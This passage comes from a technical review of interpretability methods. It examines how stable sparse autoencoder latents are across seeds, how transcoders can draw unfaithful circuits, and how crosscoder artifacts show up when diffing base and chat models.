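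The same study suggests that different seeds may describe one shared subspace with different directions, as with the rotated plane in the refusal example. The researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In the real dictionaries, too, unstable latents from different runs spanned approximately the same subspace.

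However, by the study's measure, the unstable latents of GPT-2 spanned around 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, so we learn little about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies in such a large subspace. The artificial data show that rotation within a shared subspace can produce instability, but not how much of the instability in GPT-2 comes from it.

Despite the finding that unstable latents have weak effects, the latents with the largest effects can also be unstable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Four other models showed the same pattern.

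The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, v. To reconstruct s·v, where s is large, the dictionary can use a single latent along v with activation s. It can also use two latents along cos φ·v + sin φ·u and cos φ·v − sin φ·u, where u is orthogonal to v, each with activation s/(2 cos φ), because their u components cancel. The TopK training loss is the same for these solutions as long as each fits within the k active latents, so φ and u can differ from seed to seed.

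Removing one latent of such a pair leaves an error of (s/2)·tan φ along u. This makes the latent seem very important, but much of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation within the dictionary. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside v, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

An L1 penalty should prevent the problem because it penalizes total activation, which is s/cos φ for the pair and only s for the single latent. Adding one to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. Subtracting the component along v before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Even after this subtraction, only 44% to 68% of latents across the whole dictionary had a match.

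These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Latents of this kind make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so random groups of unstable latents contain few of them. But they are concentrated at the top of importance rankings, where researchers who trace circuits often start. Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in which one direction is less dominant, did not have this problem, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents had a match.

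### Steering with fifteen dictionaries

Two dictionaries with different latents might still control a model equally well. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this on AION-1, an open transformer trained on astronomical survey data. The model can take in an image along with a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Moving this map by 25 pixels while the image stayed the same changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

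Kendiukhov tested whether adding a vector to the model's internal activations could undo the damage, measuring recovery on a scale where 0% is the estimate with the displaced map and 100% is the estimate with the true one. The simplest vector was a difference of means, the average activation with true maps minus the average with displaced maps. For the dictionaries, the vector came from the latents that were much more active with true maps than with displaced ones. All the vectors, including a random control, had the same length, and Kendiukhov fixed the intervention strength in advance.

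The fifteen dictionaries covered three widths (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents) and three sparsity levels (16, 32 and 64 active latents), with two extra seeds for each width at the middle sparsity. All used the same layer and test.

| Source of the vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Fifteen dictionaries | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis, with 16, 32 or 64 components | 68.1% to 73.4% |

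Every dictionary beat the random direction, so each had captured something relevant. But only two beat the difference of means, which takes a single subtraction, and only one beat principal component analysis (a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance).

Changing only the seed shifted recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points. At a width of 2,048 with 32 active latents, three seeds gave 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A researcher who had used only one of the first two seeds would have reported that dictionaries roughly match the difference of means, but with only the third, that they do clearly worse. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and the 18.4-point range depends on one low result. The best configuration, with 32,768 latents and 16 active, recovered 74.7%, but this could be partly luck because Kendiukhov trained it with only one seed.

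Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionary would work for steering. The dictionary with the lowest error left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5%. The best one for steering left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents were ever active. These results come from one model and one target, and the percentages depend on the set-up. For example, the difference of means recovered 46% in a separate test with a different scale of intervention.

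Language models provide similar evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs for the same layer from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma models. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how well steering with an SAE balanced safety against usefulness. Reconstruction scores can be misleading. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

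Seeds also affect scores on standard benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each. On a test of how well the single best latent detects a labelled concept, 71% of the variance in scores came from the seed and 5% from the variant. But reconstruction metrics ranked the four variants identically for every seed. Reconstruction is therefore easy to compare across dictionaries, though in the steering tests it was a poor guide to which dictionary to use.

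Some causal property may be stable even when latents are not. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, make this claim about small neural networks trained to solve differential equations. Their dictionaries were very unstable, with a mean similarity of 0.353 between matched latents and only 1.5% of latents above 0.7. They used an L1 penalty, which usually helps, but 77 to 141 latents were active at once on 128-dimensional activations, so the decompositions were hardly sparse. Even so, removing a latent aligned with a physical quantity changed the solution mainly in a limited region of space and time. They conclude that this localisation belongs to the network and not to a particular dictionary.

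The experiment does not establish this claim. Patil and colleagues cite a small spread between networks trained with different seeds, but testing the claim would require comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same network. They report a spread below 0.05 for four of six equations, but their main results list standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, which seem to cover different physical quantities as well as seeds. Their networks' output is also linear in the activations they study. Removing a latent therefore changes the output at each point by the latent's activation there times a fixed number, so a localised effect shows only that the latent is active in a limited region.

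### Where to measure an ablation

Nearly identical latents from two dictionaries can appear to have different effects because of where researchers ablate them. A latent may be active on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually ablate it at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same model, a large share of the latents with almost identical directions had different top tokens. If anything, Gemma Scope should understate the problem, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs were initialised with the same seed.

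To separate the effect of position from other differences, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same initial directions, so latent i had the same origin in each. Each SAE differed in one choice, such as the learning rate, the sparsity or the order of the data. Any two of them agreed on a latent's top token only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where the latent was active. Agreement was rarer with a larger body of text because it contained more candidate tokens.

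Noël then measured each latent's effect twice, first at each dictionary's own top tokens and then at tokens where the latent was active in all six dictionaries. Differences between dictionaries in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each dictionary used its own tokens, but an amount indistinguishable from zero when all six used the same tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 11.9% and 2.4%.

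This shows that a good part of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of token, which is easy to fix by using a common one. But the fix applies only to latents that all six dictionaries activate at common positions, which were 93 of the 240 in the Gemma 2 sample. Over the full sample, with separate tokens, the disagreement was 18.4% of the variance. The excluded latents are those whose activations differ most between dictionaries, and using a common token cannot determine their effects.

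### Making dictionaries more reproducible

The simplest remedy is to go back to an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, such an SAE with an L0 of 62 had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 had 52% stable and 10% unstable. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. The L1 penalty also encourages the merging and absorption described in the previous section, so seeds may agree more because the penalty distorts all of their dictionaries in the same way.

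Nelson and colleagues instead change the architecture. They allow negative activations, which removes the need for pairs of opposite latents, and add a loss term that keeps the directions of latents active together close to orthogonal. A second version also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. On artificial data, this full version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. But on Pythia-160M it was slightly less stable than a plain TopK SAE (0.80 against 0.81), and allowing negative activations alone gave the best result, 0.87. The overlap between active latents followed the same order. The full version's improvement on artificial data did not carry over to Pythia-160M, perhaps because real activations are not exact sparse sums of fixed directions.

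In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries without an encoder. For each input, they search for the latent activations that best balance reconstruction and sparsity given the current dictionary, refit the sizes of those activations without the sparsity penalty, and then update the dictionary. Over 36 configurations on two vision and two language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.78. These are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure. Training a wide dictionary on Pythia-160M took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE, and the method has not been tried on models with billions of parameters.

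Their work also suggests that duplicate latents can inflate stability scores. Suppose two dictionaries of 100 latents each contain 60 copies of one shared direction and 40 directions that the other dictionary lacks. Then 60% of latents match, even if each latent can be matched only once, although the dictionaries share only one of their 41 distinct directions. Choi and colleagues' method showed a similar effect on CLIP, a model of images and text. Without a penalty on similar latents, it scored 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. With the penalty, only one latent was a near-duplicate, and the score fell to 0.78. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how many latents are duplicates or never active.

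Another option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the latents most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as a standard SAE and contained few unstable latents. This method requires several training runs, and some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Selecting for recurrence also discards latents from subspaces that SAEs with different seeds divide up differently, even if the model uses those subspaces.

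Lim and colleagues predict stability without retraining, using six statistics of a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70m, their classifier ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, latents with closer neighbours were more stable. The test left out latents that matched in some runs but not in others, so it covers only the clear cases. The classifier also did worse when they trained it on an early stage of SAE training and applied it to a later one.

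Reproducibility matters more if reproducible latents are also more accurate. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions, but those data were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a protein structure prediction model. Among the latents that best matched known biological concepts, the correlation between stability and how well they matched was 0.51. Much of that reflected differences between types of concept, and within a type the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

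Agreement between seeds also does not settle disagreements between methods. On CLIP, an ordinary ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles. Choi and colleagues' dictionary had five latents, for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, that each had a similarity above 0.7 with the ReLU latent. The five had similarities of about 0.5 with one another, roughly what one would expect if they shared only the ReLU latent's direction (0.7² = 0.49). Retraining either dictionary with more seeds would not show whether CLIP has one beer-bottle feature or five.

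## Why different transcoders can draw different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers trace a circuit by linking latents across many layers, so the choice of dictionary affects both which concepts and how many steps they see. The circuits differ most clearly between per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to later layers as well as their own.

### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

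An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew such graphs for models at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They start by training a cross-layer transcoder. For the second layer of a model, leaving out bias terms, it computes

a₂ = JumpReLU(E₂x₂)

ŷ₂ = D₁₂a₁ + D₂₂a₂

Here x₂ is the residual stream that the layer reads, a₁ and a₂ are the latent activations in layers 1 and 2, and ŷ₂ is the reconstruction of the second MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. D₁₂ contains the directions that first-layer latents write into the second layer. A per-layer transcoder has no D₁₂ term.

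Replacing the model's MLPs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and add back each reconstruction's error, so the output matches the original model's exactly.

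The graph's nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The edge from one latent to another is again the first latent's activation times a weight, but here the weight is fixed only for that prompt. The edges into a latent add up to its input before JumpReLU. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically removing nine nodes in ten and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

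Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops at the first error node. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so on a multiple-choice question it can show that the model copied "B" from the correct option but not how the model picked that option.

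The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that its steps are right. Even a transcoder with no latents would match, because the error nodes would contain every MLP output. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the resulting changes. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that steering experiments confirm a direct edge between two latents almost automatically, because the intervention uses the same directions that defined the edge. Testing the graph therefore requires checking the effects of the second latent on a third or on the output.

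### A two-step network redrawn as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

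The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So i is 1 only when both XORs are true.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. In the per-layer transcoder, the second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h and were active only when the answer was true, like the real neuron i. The cross-layer transcoder used eight latents, all in the first layer. Four each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. Together the eight latents form a lookup table, and a graph drawn from it goes straight from the inputs to the answer. But in the real network, nothing else can produce the answer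 if neuron i is deleted.

Some counting shows why a sparsity penalty can favour this. A latent such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active on exactly one of the 16 inputs, so a dictionary can afford a separate latent for each input. On four inputs, those with a = b and c = d, every neuron is zero and no latent is needed. The average numbers of active units in three exact descriptions are then:

| Description | First layer | Second layer | Total |
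|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Sparsest per-layer transcoder | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sparsest cross-layer transcoder | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The cross-layer transcoder doesn't need a second-layer latent because a first-layer latent that is already active can also write the answer. The sparsest per-layer transcoder also differs from the network, because it merges the two XORs within the first layer, but it has to keep the second step. The trained cross-layer transcoder had about two active latents per input, well above the minimum, so counting the latents needed explains which way sparsity pushes the transcoder better than it explains the particular solution that training found.

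### Why writing to more layers costs so little

Real training penalises the size of a latent's output as well as the number of latents. In Ameisen and colleagues' loss, an active latent costs

λ tanh(c‖D‖a)

where a is its activation, λ and c are constants, and D is all of its output directions joined into one long vector. Suppose that a latent writes a vector of length r to each of N layers. Then ‖D‖ is r√N. Writing to 16 layers gives a length of 4r, whereas 16 separate latents would have lengths adding up to 16r. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, writing to another layer adds next to nothing. With a TopK transcoder, which only limits how many latents are active, the extra layers are free.

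Models often strengthen the same direction over several layers. A per-layer transcoder needs a new latent each time, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for several layers, which is part of its appeal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen latents with per-layer transcoders, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in layer 1. For one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But the per-layer graph for Copenhagen also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

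The researchers who gave the XOR example think the most promising fix is to penalise the sum of the lengths at each layer, so that writing to N layers incurs N times the penalty, but they had not tried it. A reader who had tried it on cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to the spread of active latents across layers. This may be because tanh levels off, so a latent near the ceiling incurs about the same penalty under either rule.

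Crosscoders trained on several layers at once have a related weakness. *fmxcoders* reports that crosscoder latents have output directions of similar size across layers, but that only one or two layers effectively drive each latent's activation. So a latent that writes to many layers is poor evidence that the model computes something across all of them.

### A single layer is enough for the wrong mechanism

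Per-layer transcoders can also invent a mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On sparse random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these two latents for each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional latent that responded to p and output p, and the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates shifted to be inactive on p. This lowers the sparsity penalty because p needs one active latent instead of three. But the network treats p like any other input, so anyone who read the transcoder as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised p. Such additional latents became more common with more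 repetition and with a stronger sparsity penalty.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. In the real network, a small change in x₁ affects only y₁. The memorising latent has the form p·ReLU(λp·x − b), so near p a small change in x₁ also changes y₂ and y₃. One can add a penalty on the difference between the two sets of derivatives (the Jacobian matrices):

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

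Computing the penalty in full would take a great deal of compute, but random directions give an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, though some other latents stayed slightly rotated. Olah calls the note preliminary and mentions two complications. A transcoder might match the derivatives using barely active latents with large weights. And in a model with superposition, some of the derivatives come from interference between features, which a good description should leave out.

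Olah also distinguishes SAEs from transcoders. An SAE describes activations, and an awkward description makes the model's computation harder to follow without misstating it. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can produce the right outputs by a different method from the model's. The usual comparisons of the two would not reveal this, because a memorising latent like the one Olah describes can still be interpretable and predict well. In a blind rating, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* counted 41 of 50 transcoder latents as interpretable and 38 of 50 SAE latents. At a given sparsity, inserting a transcoder into the model also harmed its predictions no more than inserting an SAE did, although the learning rate had been tuned only for transcoders.

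### Evidence from language models

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models, their early layers should have more active latents than their later ones. The XOR study trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active in each. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were trained jointly to match the cross-layer set-up, the numbers were similar across layers.

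They then drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative share of the output rose roughly linearly with layer depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the output came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled, because the two sets of transcoders came from different groups. The write-up also gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in a caption.

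Both results fit the theory but do not establish it. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to merge repeated latents into the earliest one, so it should lean towards early layers even when it describes the model correctly. The researchers similarly note that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between. They suggest telling the two apart by blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers only add to the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

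Their most concrete example is the MIT licence, a short software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of latents in late layers produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the prediction comes largely from general grammar, with memorisation adding a correction. In the cross-layer graph, a "sell" latent and a latent for the commas in this particular list connect mostly to latents in the first two layers, which looks like pure memorisation. The researchers searched for a cross-layer counterpart to the verb-list group and found none.

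There is some independent evidence for the verb-list latents. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. So the model seems to have a general direction for this verb form, and the cross-layer transcoder seems to lack a latent for it. It is less clear whether that direction matters for the memorised prediction. Reversing an activation has a larger effect than removing it would, and pushing on a direction can change the verb form even if the direction contributed little to the original prediction. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be correct and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

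### Does a skipped step matter?

When the researchers posted these results online, some readers doubted that the XOR example showed a problem. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Another pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked why it should matter which circuit one sees. The researchers replied that two procedures can give the same output for every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do, and that the purpose of using a transcoder is to learn which procedure the model uses.

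The four hand-built latents of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) give the same i as the network on the 16 training inputs and on every input between −1 and 1. Outside that range they can fail. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives i = 1 and the lookup table built from these latents gives 0. The suggested test would therefore miss the difference if it used only inputs between −1 and 1.

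Blocking the second layer from reading e, f, g and h distinguishes the two accounts on ordinary inputs. It should destroy the answer if the two-step account is right, but not if the lookup account is. The disagreement over the word "faithful" therefore matters less than it seems. A researcher who only wants to predict outputs can accept the lookup table within the range where it works. But a researcher needs the actual steps to know what happens when part of the model is removed or retrained, or to check whether a model calculated the answer or recalled it.

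### From Dallas to Austin

Some circuits do reappear with different tools. Anthropic's original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that other groups have since reimplemented the method, and that on Gemma 2 2B "Texas" latents again came before "say Austin" latents. They also saw shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

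Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar path in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons. They traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the original study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

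The match in labels is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Each study also used a different model, so the findings support a claim about how language models tend to answer such questions more than a claim about any one model. Still, the intermediate step is probably real. A cross-layer transcoder kept "Texas" in its graph even though such transcoders are biased towards skipping intermediate steps, which makes the evidence stronger. The balance between the two-step path and the shortcut is much less certain, because the choice of transcoder would distort it.

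Replication by a new group is weaker evidence if it uses the same kind of instrument than if it uses a different one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that multilingual models form a shared, language-independent space in their middle layers, in line with Anthropic's account of multilingual structure in Haiku. This agreement makes it unlikely that the finding is an accident of one model or training run, but a bias common to all cross-layer transcoders would affect both studies.

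### Three accounts of "greater-than"

The best comparison on a single model is about how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model gives most of its probability to endings above 32.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching, which replaces what one component sends along a chosen route without changing what it sends elsewhere. They took the replacement values from the same sentences with a start year ending in "01". They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. To test this circuit, they gave the original sentences only to the circuit's connections and the "01" sentences to the rest of the model. The probability of valid years minus that of invalid years was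 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When they swapped the two sets of sentences, the difference was −36.6%.

Per-layer transcoders led to much the same explanation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* traced the behaviour to latents in the layer-10 MLP, which received the year through an attention head in layer 9 that Hanna and colleagues had also found. Each of the main latents responded to a range of start years and promoted the years after that range.

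The latents look stranger with a cross-layer transcoder. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that some promote large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so one could favour 62 even when the start year ends in 90. Others are extremely narrow. One affects the output only if the start year ends in 11, and another only if it ends in 06 to 14. There is also a latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task.

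The architecture could explain the difference, since a sparsity penalty encourages narrow latents, but so could the way each study chose its units. Hanna and colleagues averaged over many sentences, and the per-layer study ranked latents by how much their activations varied over all 100 possible start years. Goodfire selected latents from the graph of one sentence, with the start year 1711, and then examined them on the other years. With any dictionary, that procedure would favour latents specific to 11. Goodfire suggests that selecting over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Running the same selection on both kinds of transcoder would be an easy way to find out.

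All three accounts are consistent with the coarser claim that attention carries the start year to the end of the sentence and late MLPs then favour higher numbers. Goodfire's most influential latents were also in later layers, which shows that cross-layer transcoders do not always shift the computation into the first two layers. The reason is that a latent reads only the residual stream at its own token position. A cross-layer transcoder can skip MLP steps at the final position, but its latents there cannot use the start year until attention heads have moved it to that position.

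### Tracing circuits in neurons

Since all transcoders approximate the model, a useful check is to trace the circuit without one. Arora and colleagues did this using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, although most researchers had assumed that neurons were too polysemantic and too numerous for this. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, set all others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of it, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of it. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller.

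Arora and colleagues' result depended on two choices. First, they used the neurons themselves, before the MLP's second matrix mixes them, whereas earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where nothing singles out individual directions. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated influence with a single gradient through a linearised copy of the model, instead of averaging gradients over several intermediate activation values as is usual. With the usual method, neurons still looked less sparse than SAE latents.

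The greater-than study reached the opposite conclusion for GPT-2's layer-10 MLP, where it took many more neurons to match a handful of transcoder latents. But it ranked neurons by how much their activations varied, and a neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer. It also set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, and GPT-2 uses a simpler kind of MLP than Llama. Any of these could explain the different results, so neither study establishes how sparse neuron circuits are in general.

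Using neurons avoids the problems of a trained dictionary, since there is no reconstruction error, no training seed and no unit that can write past a later layer. But the graph still depends on the researcher's choice of influence estimate, ablation value and threshold for keeping a neuron, and someone has to group and label the neurons that remain. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand in their study of state capitals. For the MIT licence example, a neuron-level graph of Gemma 2 2B would be a natural next step. If it contained neurons that respond to lists of verbs, and setting them to their average values made "sell" less likely, the per-layer account would gain support that doesn't depend on a transcoder.

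## A diagnosed artifact: concepts that seemed to exist only in a fine-tuned model

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on conversations. Model diffing compares the two models' internals to find what fine-tuning changed, including any unintended behaviour. A crosscoder looks well suited to this because it describes both models with one dictionary. The first crosscoders found thousands of latents that seemed to belong to only one model. When other researchers checked such latents in five pairs of open models, they judged that between about half and nearly all of them had been wrongly identified as belonging to only one model.

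### One set of activations, two decoders

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations, h_base and h_chat, at one layer. Leaving out the output biases, it computes

fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·h_base + vⱼ·h_chat + tⱼ)

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼbⱼ

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼcⱼ

Latent j has a single activation, fⱼ, but separate output directions bⱼ and cⱼ for the base and chat models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained it to minimise the average of

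‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

If a latent is no use for reconstructing the base model, bⱼ should shrink to nothing. The relative-norm score measures this:

score = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

A score of 1 means bⱼ has zero length, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

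Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model and found that the relative norms fell into three obvious clusters. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of these.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found more reasons to be suspicious of model-specific latents. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts, and the two models had nearly equal numbers of them. The researchers attributed this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so a model-specific latent has to cover more to be worth including. When they designated some latents as shared and gave those a lower sparsity penalty, the model-specific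 ones became easier to interpret. This explained why the model-specific latents had been hard to interpret, but left open whether the other model lacked the concepts.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the loss can produce a false chat-only latent. In one, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that would have helped reconstruct the base model.

Suppose that a concept lies along the same unit direction in both models, with strength p, and hold the latent's activation at 1. For each model, the crosscoder then has to choose a decoder length s that minimises

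(p − s)² + λs

The best choice is s = max(0, p − λ/2). Suppose λ is 0.8 and the concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The chat decoder shrinks to 0.6 and the base decoder to 0, so the score is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. The true strengths would give a score of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. With this λ and chat strength, any concept up to 52% as strong in the base model as in the chat model would count as chat-only. Without shrinkage, the limit would be 20%.

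This happens because the penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions. If it instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, both decoders in the example would shrink by the same proportion, to about 0.62 and 0.19, and the score would stay at 0.85. Lindsey and colleagues knew that the joint version gave a better trade-off between error and L0, but they recommended it only where model-specific latents did not matter. Adding the lengths was meant to reveal such latents, but it can also create them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirm that it encourages latents to be specific to one model.

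### Latent decoupling

The other failure, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept between two latents. Suppose one shared latent with activation α represents the concept in both models. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation α, can replace it. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty:

α(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) = α‖b‖ + α‖c‖

The loss therefore does not favor the shared latent. More realistically, a concept might be active in both models on some tokens and in only one on others. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, which frees a latent for something else. Its chat-only latent is then active on many tokens where the concept is also active in the base model.

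### Checking a latent against the raw activations

Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, ignores the base decoder. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's own activations:

β_base = Σ fⱼ(cⱼ·h_base) / (‖cⱼ‖² Σ fⱼ²)

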